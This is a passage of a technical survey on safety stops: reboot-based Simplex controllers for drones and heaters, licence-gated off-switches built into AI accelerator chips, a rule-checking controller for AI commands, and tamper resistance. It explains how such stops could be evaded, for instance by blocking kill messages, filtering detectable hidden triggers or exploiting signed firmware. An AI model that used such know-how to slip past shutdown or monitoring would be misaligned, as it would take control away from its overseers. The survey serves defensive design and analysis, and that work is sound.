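- The reachable set Reach₌T(x, C) contains every state the machine could be in after exactly T units of time, starting from x under controller C. Reach≤T(x, C) contains every state it could pass through up to that time.

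R is usually smaller than S. A helicopter falling fast just above the table is still undamaged, but its motors may be too weak to stop the fall.

To find R, Abdi and colleagues approximate the machine by linear equations, ẋ = Ax + Bu, where x is the machine's state and u is the command to the motors or heaters. An optimisation program then looks for a control rule u = Kx and a matrix P such that xᵀPx keeps shrinking while the rule is in force. The program also chooses P so that every state with xᵀPx < 1 is admissible and calls for a command that the motors or heaters can carry out. If xᵀPx starts below 1, it stays below 1 under this rule, so these states are recoverable. Engineers have used the same method to design automated landing manoeuvres for the F-16 fighter aircraft.

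### From one restart to the next

The safety controller only keeps the machine safe. A separate mission controller does the useful work, and it is the part that an attacker may take over. The two alternate in a cycle:

1. A small separate timer restarts the processor. The motors keep following the last command they received.
2. The processor loads the original software from read-only storage. Its network and debugging connections stay closed, so nobody can attack it from outside.
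3. The safety controller steers the machine while a second program reads the sensors and looks for a safe time for the next restart.
4. If the machine is too close to danger for any restart time to be safe, the safety controller keeps control and the search starts again.
5. Once the program finds a safe time, it sends it to the timer. The timer accepts one value per cycle and ignores all others until it has fired.
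6. The connections open and the mission controller takes over.

Let δ be the time until the timer fires, Tᵣ the time that the reboot takes, and Tα the time allowed for recovery afterwards. SC stands for the safety controller and UC for an untrusted controller, which may issue any command at all. According to the paper's safety theorem, a restart after δ is safe if three conditions hold:

1. Reach≤δ+Tᵣ(x, UC) ⊆ S
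2. Reach≤Tα(Reach₌δ+Tᵣ(x, UC), SC) ⊆ S
3. Reach₌Tα(Reach₌δ+Tᵣ(x, UC), SC) ⊆ R

In words, the attacker cannot make the machine unsafe before the reboot ends. Whatever state the attacker leaves it in, the safety controller can then keep the machine admissible for the time Tα and have it in a recoverable state at the end of that time. The reboot counts as the attacker's time because the motors may still be following the attacker's last command.

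The proof is short. Suppose the machine became unsafe at some moment. The first condition rules out any moment before the end of the reboot, and the second rules out the recovery period. After that the machine is in R, from which the safety controller never lets it leave S. The safety controller stays in charge until the program finds another δ that meets the conditions, so the same argument covers the next cycle. The guarantee therefore needs no trigger:

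∀u ∀t: A → x(t) ∈ S

Here u is again any behaviour of the upper software and A the assumptions.

Nobody knows what the attacker will do, so the program calculates where the machine could go under every command that the motors or heaters can carry out. It uses a fast method from *Real-Time Reachability for Verified Simplex Design*, which encloses the possible states in boxes. The boxes also contain some states that the machine cannot reach, so the calculated window is shorter than necessary but never too long, provided that the equations describe the machine correctly.

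### A slow machine and a fast one

Suppose a room is at 24°C and its heating system can recover from any temperature up to 29°C. The admissible limit might be 30°C, with the last degree held back because a warm floor goes on heating the air after the heaters are off. At worst, an attacker can raise the temperature by 0.5°C a minute, and a reboot takes one minute. If cooling the room to its lower limit would take longer, then

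δ ≤ (29 − 24) / 0.5 − 1 = 9 minutes

The room would need ten minutes to reach 29°C, and the reboot would take the last minute. If the room were already at 28.5°C, the attacker would need only one minute, and the reboot would take all of it. The safety controller would then have to cool the room before it could hand over control.

A drone leaves much less time. Suppose one is hovering five metres above the ground, its motors can lift twice its weight, and the worst an attacker can do is switch them off. Once the safety controller restores full power, the drone needs as much height to stop falling as it has already lost, so the controller has to take over within the first 2.5 metres, which the drone falls in about 0.71 seconds. A reboot of 0.39 seconds leaves 0.32 seconds for the mission controller to run. If the drone hovers at one metre, the whole window is 0.32 seconds, less than the reboot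 takes, so the mission controller could not run at all.

The factory robot arm has the same problem. If its tip moves at two metres a second, it travels 78 centimetres during a 0.39-second reboot. The method could not protect a person standing closer than that unless the safety controller were always in control, and then the arm would do no work. Cutting the motor power through a relay is much better suited to this case.

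### Tests on a helicopter and a simulated warehouse

Abdi and colleagues tested the method on a laboratory helicopter with two fans, which had to avoid hitting the surface below, and on a simulation of the warehouse. A commercial development board, the ZedBoard, controlled both, and a simple microcontroller served as the restart timer.

They assumed that the attacker was already inside the system and tried four attacks:

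- On the helicopter, the attack shut down the mission controller at a random moment.
- In another helicopter test, it replaced the sensor readings with false ones.
- In the most severe helicopter test, it switched off the fans as soon as each isolated interval ended.
- In the warehouse, it turned both heaters to full power, with the room at 25°C and the air outside at 45°C.

The helicopter never hit the surface, and the warehouse controller restarted before the room reached 30°C. In the most severe test, the helicopter sank in every cycle until the safety controller lifted it again, and it made no progress along its planned route. So an attacker who returned after every restart could stop the helicopter from doing its job but could not crash it. A free-flying drone under the same attack would eventually run out of battery, so the safety limits for a real drone would have to include its remaining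 charge.

These tests show that the timer, the reboot and the calculation work together on real hardware. They are weaker evidence of how the method would fare against an attacker looking for a flaw in it, because the defenders wrote the attacks.

The mission controller can't work during a reboot or an isolated interval. *Preserving Physical Safety Under Cyber Attacks* (Abdi, Chen and colleagues, 2019) reduces this downtime with a second version that uses TrustZone, a trusted execution environment in many Arm processors. The safety controller runs in the protected part and takes over at the calculated time without a reboot. Switching takes less than 12 microseconds instead of 390 milliseconds.

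| | Helicopter | Warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| Longest safety window | 1.23 s | 6,235 s |
| Longest time to the next restart, after subtracting the reboot | 0.84 s | 6,235 s |
| Share of time for the mission controller, with restarts | 51.2% | 99.9% |
| Share of time for the mission controller, with TrustZone | 85.1% | 99.9% |

The table gives the longest safety windows that the calculation found, and the windows shrink as the machine approaches a limit. In the 2017 paper, the helicopter's mission controller was available 64.3 per cent of the time, but that average is weighted towards the states a helicopter is usually in. TrustZone more than tripled the range of states in which the mission controller could run, because many of the helicopter's safety windows are shorter than a reboot. TrustZone made almost no difference to the warehouse, where Abdi and colleagues recommend the cheaper restarts.

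The cycle is meant to keep a machine working and has no command to stop it permanently, but adding one looks easy. The sensors still work during the isolated interval, so the clean software could read a wired stop button as it reads the sensors, then bring the machine to rest. Stopping would take at most δ + Tᵣ plus the time the machine needs to come to rest. For the warehouse this could be more than an hour and a half, so the builder would have to set a shorter limit on δ.

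### Reinfection and other objections

A restart removes the attacker's program but not the flaw that let it in, so the attacker can break in again during the next cycle. Abdi and colleagues reply that their guarantee already allows for this, because they assume that the attacker takes over the moment the connections open, and each new attack starts from a state that the clean software has just checked. The theorem supports this reply with respect to physical damage. To make repeated attacks harder, they also have the software create and run its tasks in a different order after every restart.

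The reply does not work if the builder restarts at fixed intervals without calculating a window, which Abdi and colleagues consider for machines whose windows are too short to be practical. Let p be the chance that an attacker does damage within one interval. If each restart gives the attacker a fresh and equal chance, the probability of damage after k intervals is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If the chance of damage in each interval between restarts is two per cent, the chance of damage at least once in 50 intervals is 64 per cent. Restarts help against attacks that need longer than one interval to prepare, but they can increase the risk if most of the danger comes soon after a start. Abdi and colleagues describe a hypothetical system with two periods of danger, one around 30 time units after the start and one around 350. Restarting it every 20 units made damage more likely between 100 and 380 units than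 leaving it alone, because each restart brought the early danger back.

Two related designs, *FIRED* (2017) and *YOLO*, combine frequent resets with random changes to the software, so that the same method of attack does not keep working. *YOLO* resets every few seconds and relies on inertia to carry the machine through each reset. Abdi and colleagues object that *FIRED*'s restart times come from experiments rather than formal analysis. An interval that was safe in every test may still be too long for a state that nobody tested.

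An attacker could also alter the stored software, and a restart would then bring the attack back. Abdi and colleagues rule this out by assuming read-only storage. Their prototype loaded its software from flash memory, which programs can normally rewrite, so a real product would need extra protection such as CIDER's write latch. *Work-in-Progress* (Hounsinou, Banerjee and colleagues, 2021) adds secure boot. When a single byte of the operating system was changed, the test board did not start it. Over 1,000 runs, secure boot added about 29 milliseconds on average to a boot of roughly five seconds.

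The check takes little time, but a five-second boot is four times as long as the helicopter's longest window. The system also locks itself when a check fails, which can be dangerous too. Hounsinou and colleagues put the safety controller on separate hardware, where it can keep running. If it shared the locked processor, as in the design by Abdi and colleagues, nothing would keep the helicopter in the air.

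Attacks on the sensors themselves are harder to deal with. A restart removes false readings that an attacker has inserted into the software, as the helicopter test showed. But if somebody jams or deceives the sensor, the clean software calculates its window from the wrong state. Abdi and colleagues assume that such attacks do not happen, so their guarantee does not cover them and the objection remains unanswered. Falsified readings are a problem for many other stops as well.

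The researchers say designers can measure the lost working time in advance and decide whether the protection is worth it. They chose the helicopter because it is especially unstable, and they expect most other machines to lose less time. Frequent restarts also erase the processor's memory, so a device may never have time to log in to a remote server. The TrustZone version keeps the memory, but it also leaves the attacker's program in place. The prototype therefore did a full restart at random in about one cycle in a thousand, and only when the machine could safely get through it. This version's safety also depends on the isolation between the two halves of the processor, whereas the original needs only a timer and clean storage.

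The method protects only against harm that takes time to develop and that its equations describe. If the arm carries a heavier load than its model assumes, the calculated time window may be wrong. Abdi and colleagues also say that the design does not prevent data theft, which can be over long before the next restart.

### Later work and AI controllers

Researchers have since tried to shorten the interruptions. *Reinforcement Learning-based Optimal Control and Software Rejuvenation* (2023) describes a drone that restores a clean copy of its running software from protected memory when a protected timer fires. The drone holds its last command during the restoration, so an attacker may control it for the mission time plus the restoration time, the same sum as δ + Tᵣ. *Exploring Platform Reboot As A Security Measure For Cyber-Physical Systems* (Hasan, 2023) discusses restarting single applications,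 which would be faster. Hasan, who helped develop the original method, listed how often to restart and which applications to choose as open problems. Restarting one application would also not remove an attacker from the operating system.

A system can also restart only after something has gone wrong. *A Timing-Based Framework for Designing Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems under Safety Constraint* (2022) compares the fixed timer with a design that waits for the software to crash. Waiting saves working time, but the system stays corrupted until the crash, and an attacker who keeps the software running never triggers the restart.

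Since 2025, several designs have returned to Simplex as a way to use AI controllers that nobody can verify. In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) run a neural network under Linux and the safety controller in an isolated part of the same chip. Only the isolated part can operate the motors. The fallback handled unsafe behaviour on a balancing pendulum and a small rover, but each needed different safety rules. For the pendulum, the team could calculate a region much like R. Equations covering every danger a rover might meet are much harder to write, so the team set limits on its speed and its distance from obstacles instead.

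A larger recoverable region gives the AI more freedom. Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, point out that Simplex confines the complex controller to the region engineers can certify for the safe controller. Their design for a mobile robot enlarges that region by switching between several safety controllers. The robot stayed safe when they injected faults and when a controller trained by imitation drove it.

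*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes the same arrangement for machines that run on large general-purpose AI models, with the model keeping control only while the conditions for safe operation held. In these designs the safety controller usually runs alongside the AI instead of after a restart, so a compromised AI must not be able to reach it through the memory, clock or power supply they share.

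## The view that the stop should be built into AI chips

The stops discussed so far protect people from a machine that a computer controls. With advanced AI, the computation itself can be dangerous, for instance when a model searches other people's networks for flaws to exploit. The stop then has to halt the AI accelerator, the specialised chip that does the model's arithmetic. A relay in the building's power supply could cut power to the chip, but only people who control the building could use it. Petrie points out that companies often put powerful chips in places with little oversight, where somebody can steal them or use them without authorisation.

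Petrie proposes a stop that keeps chips off by default, because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that is shielded, offline and in an unknown place.

### One security block, step by step

The basic unit of the design is a security block, a small circuit that does one simple but necessary job on the chip and refuses to do it without permission. The job might be addition, or sending a data packet left if its address begins with 0 and right if it begins with 1. The block works like this:

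1. When the chip powers on, the block's usage allowance is zero, so it does no work.
2. The block generates a 128-bit nonce from a ring oscillator, a loop of logic gates whose timing varies unpredictably.
3. An ordinary controller on the chip collects the nonces of all the blocks and sends them to an authoriser, probably through the chip's owner.
4. If the authoriser approves, it signs a licence for that nonce with a private key and returns it.
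5. The block checks the signature with a public key that the manufacturer wired into the circuit. It also checks that the licence matches the current nonce.
6. If the licence is valid, the block adds a set amount to its usage allowance.
7. Each operation lowers the allowance by one.
8. When the allowance reaches zero, the block halts the logic it controls, and calculations that depend on this logic fail.

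This resembles CIDER's exchange of nonces and tickets, except that the stop is inside the chip it has to stop. Petrie treats everything outside the block as untrusted, including the controller that carries the messages, so compromised software can't raise the allowance without a valid licence. Against attacks by software alone, the argument for this design is about as strong as the one for the grenade timer, and neither has a formal proof.

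Software can attack the blocks in one other way, by running only calculations that never pass through one. Petrie proposes auditing the chip's layout to make sure that several blocks guard every path. This is Anderson's 1972 requirement that the check always be invoked, but an auditor now has to establish it for a chip with tens of billions of transistors instead of a single relay.

A halted accelerator is in a safe state in a data centre, but if it was steering a car, something else has to bring the car to the roadside.

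### Why thousands of blocks

In computer security, the defender usually has to succeed every time and the attacker only once. Petrie argues that a chip with thousands of independent blocks reverses this, because an attacker has to get past all of them without breaking the chip. Suppose an attacker can defeat any one block with probability q, and each attempt is independent of the others. The probability of defeating all n blocks is then

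qⁿ

With q = 0.999 and n = 10,000, this is about one in 22,000, so even an attacker who almost never fails would ruin nearly every chip.

One of the calculation's two conditions is that the attacker needs all the blocks. Petrie says so in one passage but speaks of "the majority" in another, and an attacker with q = 0.999 would easily defeat a majority. Whether the attacker needs them all depends on whether software can work around the blocks the attacker hasn't defeated. Manufacturers already sell accelerators with some faulty units switched off, so a designer would have to put the blocks in parts the chip can't work without.

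The other condition is that the blocks be independent of one another. Ten thousand copies of one circuit share its design errors, and a single stolen signing key would satisfy all of them. Of the four links in a stop, the blocks duplicate the decision and the power cut, but the signal still depends on one authoriser. Petrie suggests requiring several parties to sign together and using different keys for different batches of chips, but leaves open who those parties should be.

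Redundancy also raises the risk that a chip will fail for its legitimate owner. If a chip needs all 10,000 blocks to work and each has a one in 100,000 chance of failing during the chip's life, about one chip in ten will fail. Petrie acknowledges that faulty blocks could stop authorised use, but expects the methods engineers use for other circuits to keep the risk low.

The stop appears to need only a small share of a chip's transistors. A compact circuit for checking signatures takes about 9,000 logic gates, or 36,000 transistors at four per gate, and Petrie estimates about 40,000 for the whole block. Ten thousand blocks would then need 400 million transistors, which is 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion in an Nvidia H100, a widely used accelerator. Their share of the chip's area could differ, and the estimate leaves out the circuits that carry nonces and licences to and from the blocks.

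Two of Petrie's smaller figures need correcting. Petrie estimates that the blocks would send out about 10 kilobytes of nonces, but 10,000 nonces of 16 bytes come to 160 kilobytes. The difference may matter to operators of isolated data centres, who worry that secret data could leave with the nonces. The estimate of 36 trillion licences over five years fits 10,000 blocks per chip, not the stated 1,000. With either number, the chance that a new nonce repeats an old one is negligible, at most about 10⁻²⁵.

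### Variants and intended attackers

Identical blocks can fail together, so Petrie recommends mixing several designs on one chip. One variant needs no random numbers because it builds the nonce from the block's own identity number and a count of used licences. It stores the count in antifuses, tiny elements that a circuit can write once and never erase. Each licence uses up one antifuse, so five years of daily licences would need about 2,000, and five years of hourly licences about 43,800. Writing an antifuse also takes a high voltage from outside the block, which an attacker might cut off.

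Another variant replaces public-key signatures, which a future quantum computer might break, with a secret key that the block and the authoriser share. But the chip then contains a secret worth extracting. Petrie would give each block a different key, so that extracting one doesn't unlock the other blocks.

The last variant uses no cryptography. The manufacturer writes 10,000 secret bits into each block and gives the authoriser a copy. For each licence, the block picks 50 positions at random and the authoriser has to reveal the bits there. With monthly licences and some restarts, Petrie expects about 100 licences in five years, which would reveal at most 5,000 bits. An attacker who had recorded them all would still have to guess about 25 of the next 50 bits, which have 2²⁵ possible combinations. If the block allows one guess per second, trying them all takes about a year, and a correct guess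 would give the attacker one month of use.

The main attacker Petrie considers is a secret project with a budget of about a billion dollars and good hardware engineers, but no state backing. The aim is to keep such a group from unlocking 10,000 chips or more, so unlocking a few in a laboratory would not defeat it. A billion dollars spread over 10,000 chips is $100,000 per chip, so the attack has to be hard to repeat as well as hard to invent. A more ambitious version of the aim covers a state that openly tries to unlock chips it possesses, perhaps after altering their manufacture or breaking the signature scheme.

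### Firmware now or new hardware later

Embedded blocks need a new chip. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) had earlier described a version that a manufacturer could install on existing chips as a firmware update. It has a licence, a meter and an action that slows or halts the chip, the three parts that *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* identifies in any licensing scheme. The meter counts clock cycles, and Petrie's sample licence allows 10¹⁵ of them, which lasts just under a week at 1.7 GHz.

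The chip accepts a licence if the signature is valid, the device number is its own and the licence number is higher than any it has used before. It must store the last number in memory that nobody can reset, and existing chips may have only tens or hundreds of spare bits of such memory. At one bit per licence, a hundred bits would last almost two years with weekly licences but only about four days with hourly ones. Without such memory, the chip could request a new authorisation containing random data each time it starts, much as the later security blocks do.

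Owners could also save up licences and use them after the regulator stopped issuing new ones. To prevent this, Petrie proposes that the regulator require signed evidence that the chip has used its old licences before issuing more.

The main problem for a stop that has to survive compromised software is that the firmware decides whether to stop the chip. Secure boot blocks unsigned firmware, but signed firmware can still contain a flaw. Petrie notes that attackers could exploit one flawed release indefinitely on chips that nobody has updated since. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) supports licensing through firmware as a supplement to export controls and does not aim for perfect security. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* describes firmware versions as achievable in months but without strong guarantees.

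*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) makes a more ambitious proposal, known as FlexHEG. It would put each accelerator in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second computer, the guarantee processor. All data entering or leaving the accelerator passes through this processor, which can block the accelerator when a licence expires. The processor could also stop running whenever a compulsory update is due, for example every three months, until the owner installs it.

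Unlike a security block, the guarantee processor can respond to what the accelerator is doing. It could limit the total computation that goes into one model, or stop the training of a model that scores too high on a test of dangerous abilities. This requires a programmable processor with firmware that changes over time, so the trusted computing base is much larger than that of a fixed circuit. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests using three guarantee processors from different manufacturers and letting two outvote the third, but warns that one compromised processor might then be enough to sabotage the accelerator.

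Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, compares the two kinds of hardware. Scattered blocks provide redundancy but have no single protective boundary. An enclosure is easier to harden, but the processor inside it is a single point of failure, and nobody has yet worked out how much this design would slow the accelerator.

| | Firmware off-switch | FlexHEG | Embedded blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
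| What makes the decision | The chip's own firmware | A separate guarantee processor | Thousands of fixed circuits |
| What a flaw in that part's firmware allows | Continued use without a licence | Continued use without a licence | Does not apply |
| Can assess the workload | No | Yes | No |
| Works on chips already sold | Yes | In part, with added components | No |

The more secure designs take longer to deploy. In 2024, Petrie estimated three months for a first firmware prototype and about a year to deployment. The FlexHEG proposal's goal was deployment by 2027, but *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* estimates that adding the hardware to all leading accelerators would take one to four years, and that it would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years for older chips to fall out of use in the most advanced work. If manufacturers had started when that estimate appeared in April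 2025, the change would be complete between about the start of 2029 and early 2033. Components added to existing machines, such as a replacement network card, would be faster to deploy but easier to separate from the accelerator.

### What exists by late 2026

Most of this has not been built. In April 2026 Ansari reviewed 20 ways of controlling AI hardware and placed embedded off-switches among those that need research and development, a category for plausible ideas without working prototypes. Several components already exist. The H100 has secure boot and can sign reports about its own state. Intel sells processors with features that customers unlock by buying a licence. FlexHEG has a prototype that measures an accelerator's power consumption in fine detail, which could help show what a chip is doing but does not stop it.

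The closest thing to a tested stop is a circuit-level design in a Princeton undergraduate thesis, *Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor* (Forzani, 2026). Forzani wrote and checked the design for two graphics processors, TinyGPU and VortexGPU. The circuit watches data on its way to memory, at a point the operating system cannot observe, and disables or slows the processor when it recognises a 64-byte message with a valid authentication code. Checking a message takes about 1,376 clock cycles, under a microsecond at the H100's speed, and the circuit would occupy less than a millionth of the chip.

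These numbers suggest that the overhead of building a stop into a chip is encouragingly low, but Forzani's design stops the chip only when it receives a message, so an attacker can defeat it by blocking the message. Forzani tried to prevent this by hiding the message in ordinary sentences that the AI model itself has to process before the result reaches the circuit. The hidden sentences turned out to be statistically detectable, so compromised software could recognise and discard them. The stop would therefore still depend on the software above it.

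Legislators have mostly proposed measures other than a stop built into chips. The Chip Security Act, which the United States Congress was considering in November 2026, would require ways to check where advanced chips are, but does not provide for halting them. The chip industry's association called the mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". One of the bill's sponsors said that Nvidia's representatives had privately called them feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The AI Kill Switch Act, which Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) announced in July, would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down those systems.

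*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) argues that adoption is a bigger obstacle than engineering, because the few companies that design and make nearly all advanced chips would have to cooperate. Chips without a stop will also stay in use for years. Gomes accepts this because the uncontrolled share shrinks as new chips replace old ones. That is reasonable for a policy meant to work over a decade, but less so for an emergency in which the attacker can choose the old chips.

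### How long a compromised chip keeps running

A licence controls which chips may compute and how much, but not whether the software on a licensed chip works as it should. If an attacker takes over an authorised data centre, every block will keep working as designed until its allowance runs out.

Suppose chips are in constant use and renew their licences only when the old ones end. As with other default-off stops, a chip can keep running after the authoriser decides to refuse renewal, for up to the full length of its licence and for half that on average. Shorter licences reduce this time but increase the work lost when a chip can't renew. For example, suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips whose licences end at evenly spread times, and the authoriser's server is unreachable for 12 hours. With hourly licences, each chip loses an average of 11.5 hours of work. With daily licences, only half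 the chips run out during the failure, and the average loss across all chips is three hours. With 30-day licences, it is six minutes.

The table compares these losses with the exposure. Its figures are based on an assumed rate of 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second per chip, which is plausible for an H100 training a model.

| Licence | Most chip-hours after refusal | Operations in that time | Chip-hours lost in a 12-hour failure | Licences per block in five years |
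|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hour | 10,000 | 1.4 × 10²² | 115,000 | 43,800 |
| One day | 240,000 | 3.5 × 10²³ | 30,000 | 1,825 |
| 30 days | 7,200,000 | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | 1,000 | 61 |

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. An attacker who seized the data centre just after a monthly renewal could reach that threshold before the licences expired. A monthly licence is therefore a poor emergency stop, though it may be adequate against smuggling. The table also understates the losses for a single training run across all the chips, because the whole run may halt when the first licence expires.

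Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so that operators have time to restore a broken connection. A better compromise may be to renew often but keep some allowance in reserve. If a chip asks for its next licence while it still has a reserve b, it survives any failure shorter than b, and the longest it can run after a refusal is

L + b

With hourly licences and a 12-hour reserve, chips can run for up to 13 hours after new licences stop arriving, so a 12-hour failure doesn't interrupt them. Daily licences without a reserve allow up to 24 hours and protect less well against failures. The hourly scheme needs 24 times as many licences, which would be hard to store in the antifuse variant. An attacker can also use the reserve to keep the chips running.

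The reserve must also survive ordinary operation. A security block's allowance resets to zero whenever the chip loses power, so a data centre that loses power and its network connection at the same time cannot restart until someone brings it licences, on a storage device if necessary.

The allowance counts operations, so all these times assume a fully busy chip. Software that used a tenth of the chip's capacity could make a one-day licence last ten days. The embedded off-switch limits how much an attacker can compute, but it sets no deadline T unless the designer adds a clock. Limiting the amount of computation is the right approach for a large training run, but not for an attack that needs only a few minutes of computing to do harm.

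Short licences help only if somebody notices the attack. If the authoriser takes time D to notice and each licence lasts for time L, the attacker has up to D + L. If detection takes 30 days, changing from daily to hourly licences reduces the attacker's maximum time from 31 days to 30 days and one hour.

Some proposals weaken the stop so that a missed renewal is less disruptive. Ansari describes a scheme from the research organisation RAND in which an unlicensed chip falls back to one per cent of its performance. In a data centre with 10,000 chips, an attacker would keep the computing power of 100 indefinitely. Gomes prefers to restrict a chip's abilities after a missed check-in instead of shutting it down at once. Either approach may suit a regulator dealing with a careless customer, but neither reaches a safe state if a small amount of computation is dangerous.

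### Checking every command instead

Licences act too late when a single command can cause the harm. In *Governable AI*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) propose checking each command before it reaches a machine, and claim that this is provably safe even against an AI with unlimited intelligence and the worst possible intentions. Their design puts the stop in a controller, a separate computer from the one that runs the AI, rather than inside the accelerator. The controller is connected to the machine's motors and brakes, and its rule enforcement module compares each command with rules that people have written and signed. The module replaces a forbidden command with a permitted one, or with no action.

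The claim rests on six stated assumptions:

- The AI and the machine run on physically separate devices (H1).
- The AI can attack only through software and networks, which includes software attacks on hardware (H2).
- People can write rules that, if fully enforced, keep foreseeable risks from AI in check (H3).
- Each public key matches exactly one private key (CT1).
- Checking a signature exactly reverses signing (CT2).
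- No two different inputs produce the same hash (CT3).

The last three are idealised forms of ordinary cryptographic assumptions. H3 assumes much more than it seems to, because the proof takes it to mean that some set of rules lets the module turn any command, in any state of the machine, into an acceptable one. But a machine outside the recoverable states that Abdi and colleagues calculate may have no acceptable command left, so the rules for a car would have to keep the car within those states from the start.

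From these premises, Wang and colleagues derive that every command leaving the module is acceptable:

∀s ∀c: M(c, r, s) ∈ Acceptable(s)

where s is the state of the machine, c the AI's command, r the signed rules and M the module that is actually running. The signatures establish that the controller loaded the right module and the right rules. They do not establish that the module will go on working correctly while an attacker sends it data.

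For that, the proof relies on a separate list of possible attacks, and most of the answers lead to the same place:

| Attack | Why it fails, according to Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Bypassing the module | The operating system allows only the module to reach the motors |
| Compromising the operating system | The trusted platform protects it |
| Compromising the module | The trusted platform protects it |
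| Compromising the program that signs modules and rules | The trusted platform protects it |
| Compromising the trusted platform | It can protect itself under H2 |

The trusted platform consists of a TPM security chip and the software that checks each program's signature before loading it. Wang and colleagues support the last line of the table with little more than a reference to H2. But H2 excludes only physical attacks and explicitly allows the AI to attack the platform through software. The proof therefore needs a seventh assumption, that the platform withstands software attacks. The step showing that the running module behaves as its designers intended cites this assumption directly, and the final result follows from that step. Without the assumption, the proof shows only that the controller started with the correct files.

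The gap matters because, as with firmware, a program with a valid signature can still contain a flaw. Wang and colleagues argue, plausibly, that the module itself can be small enough to verify completely. But their prototype runs the module on Linux and relies on the Linux kernel, which has tens of millions of lines of code, to keep every other program away from the motors. The operating system that Anderson's panel judged too big to analyse completely was far smaller.

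In the main experiment, the language model GPT-4o-mini planned routes on small grid maps. Alone, it succeeded in 90 per cent of trials on three-by-three maps, 70 per cent on five-by-five maps and 10 per cent on seven-by-seven maps. With the module rejecting illegal moves and asking for new ones, it succeeded every time. This is good evidence that a simple filter can correct a fallible planner. When the researchers altered the module's file and the rule file, Linux blocked both from loading. It also blocked another program from opening the connection to the motors. The kernel was working correctly in all these tests, and none included an attack on it or on the platform beneath it.

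## The view that hardware isolation, attestation and secure elements give only conditional assurance

The proof in *Governable AI* needs a hardware platform that withstands attack. Many security engineers would first want to know whose attack. To them, "tamper-resistant" means little until somebody names the attacker, the attacker's access to the device and the money available. Anderson and Kuhn (1996), in *Tamper Resistance*, made the case for this attitude by describing how they and others had broken products that were on sale as secure. (Ross Anderson also helped to design the grenade timer.)

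### The attacker, the access and the budget

Anderson and Kuhn took a three-level scale of attackers from an article about IBM's security products. Clever outsiders have modest equipment and usually exploit an existing weakness. Knowledgeable insiders have specialised training and may have access to most of the system. Funded organisations can assemble teams of specialists and buy the best tools.

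For Anderson and Kuhn, though, the critical question is whether the attacker can get unsupervised access to the device. Banks used a security module, in effect a safe with a small computer inside, to check customers' PINs. Opening the lid cut power to the memory, which erased the keys. A service engineer could disable this protection on one visit and take the keys on the next. Banks accepted that risk because they kept the modules in supervised computer rooms and controlled the visits.

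Pay-TV companies had to give their cards to customers. Some early cards arrived with every channel enabled, and the broadcaster sent signals to switch off the channels the customer had not paid for. This stop command worked only if the card received a particular voltage from the decoder. Customers cheaply blocked that voltage, cancelled their subscriptions and kept watching. Petrie's antifuse counter for AI chips also needs a voltage from outside, so a security block would have to confirm that the counter has recorded a licence before honouring it.

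The owner of a factory robot arm can lock and watch its relay cabinet, roughly as the bank can with its hardware. A smuggled AI chip is more like the pay-TV card, because the attacker has possession of it. A compromised planner cannot physically tamper with hardware, so physical protection matters only once the planner, or the criminal behind it, finds a person to help.

An attacker's budget mattered less than buyers had assumed. The tools for exposing a working smartcard chip cost $30. A Cambridge team worked out the layout of the Intel 80386, a leading processor of its day, in two weeks. Machines that can rewire a chip cost several million dollars, but an attacker could rent time on one.

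The most striking case was a family of processors from Dallas Semiconductor, which a European signals security agency had described as the most secure on general sale. Kuhn extracted all the secrets from some pay-TV systems that used one of these processors, the DS5002FP. The work took less than three months in a student laboratory, with an ordinary computer and about $300 of equipment. He neither opened the chip nor broke its ciphers. The attack disproved the assumption that encrypting the traffic between the chip and its memory would protect the contents from somebody able to alter that traffic.

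After reading a draft, a senior official at a military agency told Anderson and Kuhn that nobody can keep a chip's contents from a capable, motivated opponent, and that protection can at most make the attack slower and more expensive. The only packages they knew of that were designed to withstand a funded organisation with unsupervised access were sensors for verifying arms treaties. One was a seismic sensor in a steel tube, set in concrete underground, which could usually detect an attempt to dig it out. Inspectors also made random visits. These measures work for evidence that somebody will read later, but a safety stop has to act during the attack.

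Tamper protection can also make a device less reliable. One family of smartcards had a circuit that detected an abnormally slow clock, a sign of tampering. Ordinary fluctuations at power-up triggered it so often that the card's operating system stopped using it. A default-off stop with an oversensitive tamper detector would halt production in response to ordinary fluctuations, and somebody would probably disconnect the detector.

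These chips are long obsolete, and their prices are no guide to what an attack costs today. The questions about attacker, access and budget are still relevant, and certification schemes now build them into their procedures. Under the Common Criteria, an international scheme, a laboratory evaluates a product against a document that lists the threats it should resist and the conditions its users must maintain. FIPS 140-3, the United States standard for modules that hold cryptographic keys, has four levels. The lowest requires no physical protection beyond production-grade components, while the highest requires an enclosure that detects penetration and erases the keys. Erasing the keys protects a bank, but it protects the people around a robot arm only if the arm then halts, which a certificate for a key store doesn't normally cover.

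### What each tool adds

An engineer might save the cost of a separate safety circuit by putting the program that opens the arm's relay on the main processor. Hardware vendors offer several tools to protect that program.

In secure boot, a small program in read-only memory checks the signature on the next program before running it, that program checks the one after, and so on up to the operating system. The survey *Confidential Computing across Edge-to-Cloud for Machine Learning* (2023) describes secure boot as ensuring that only authenticated software runs during boot. For the arm, this means the relay program is the manufacturer's own when the machine starts, but secure boot does not protect against an attacker who gets in later.

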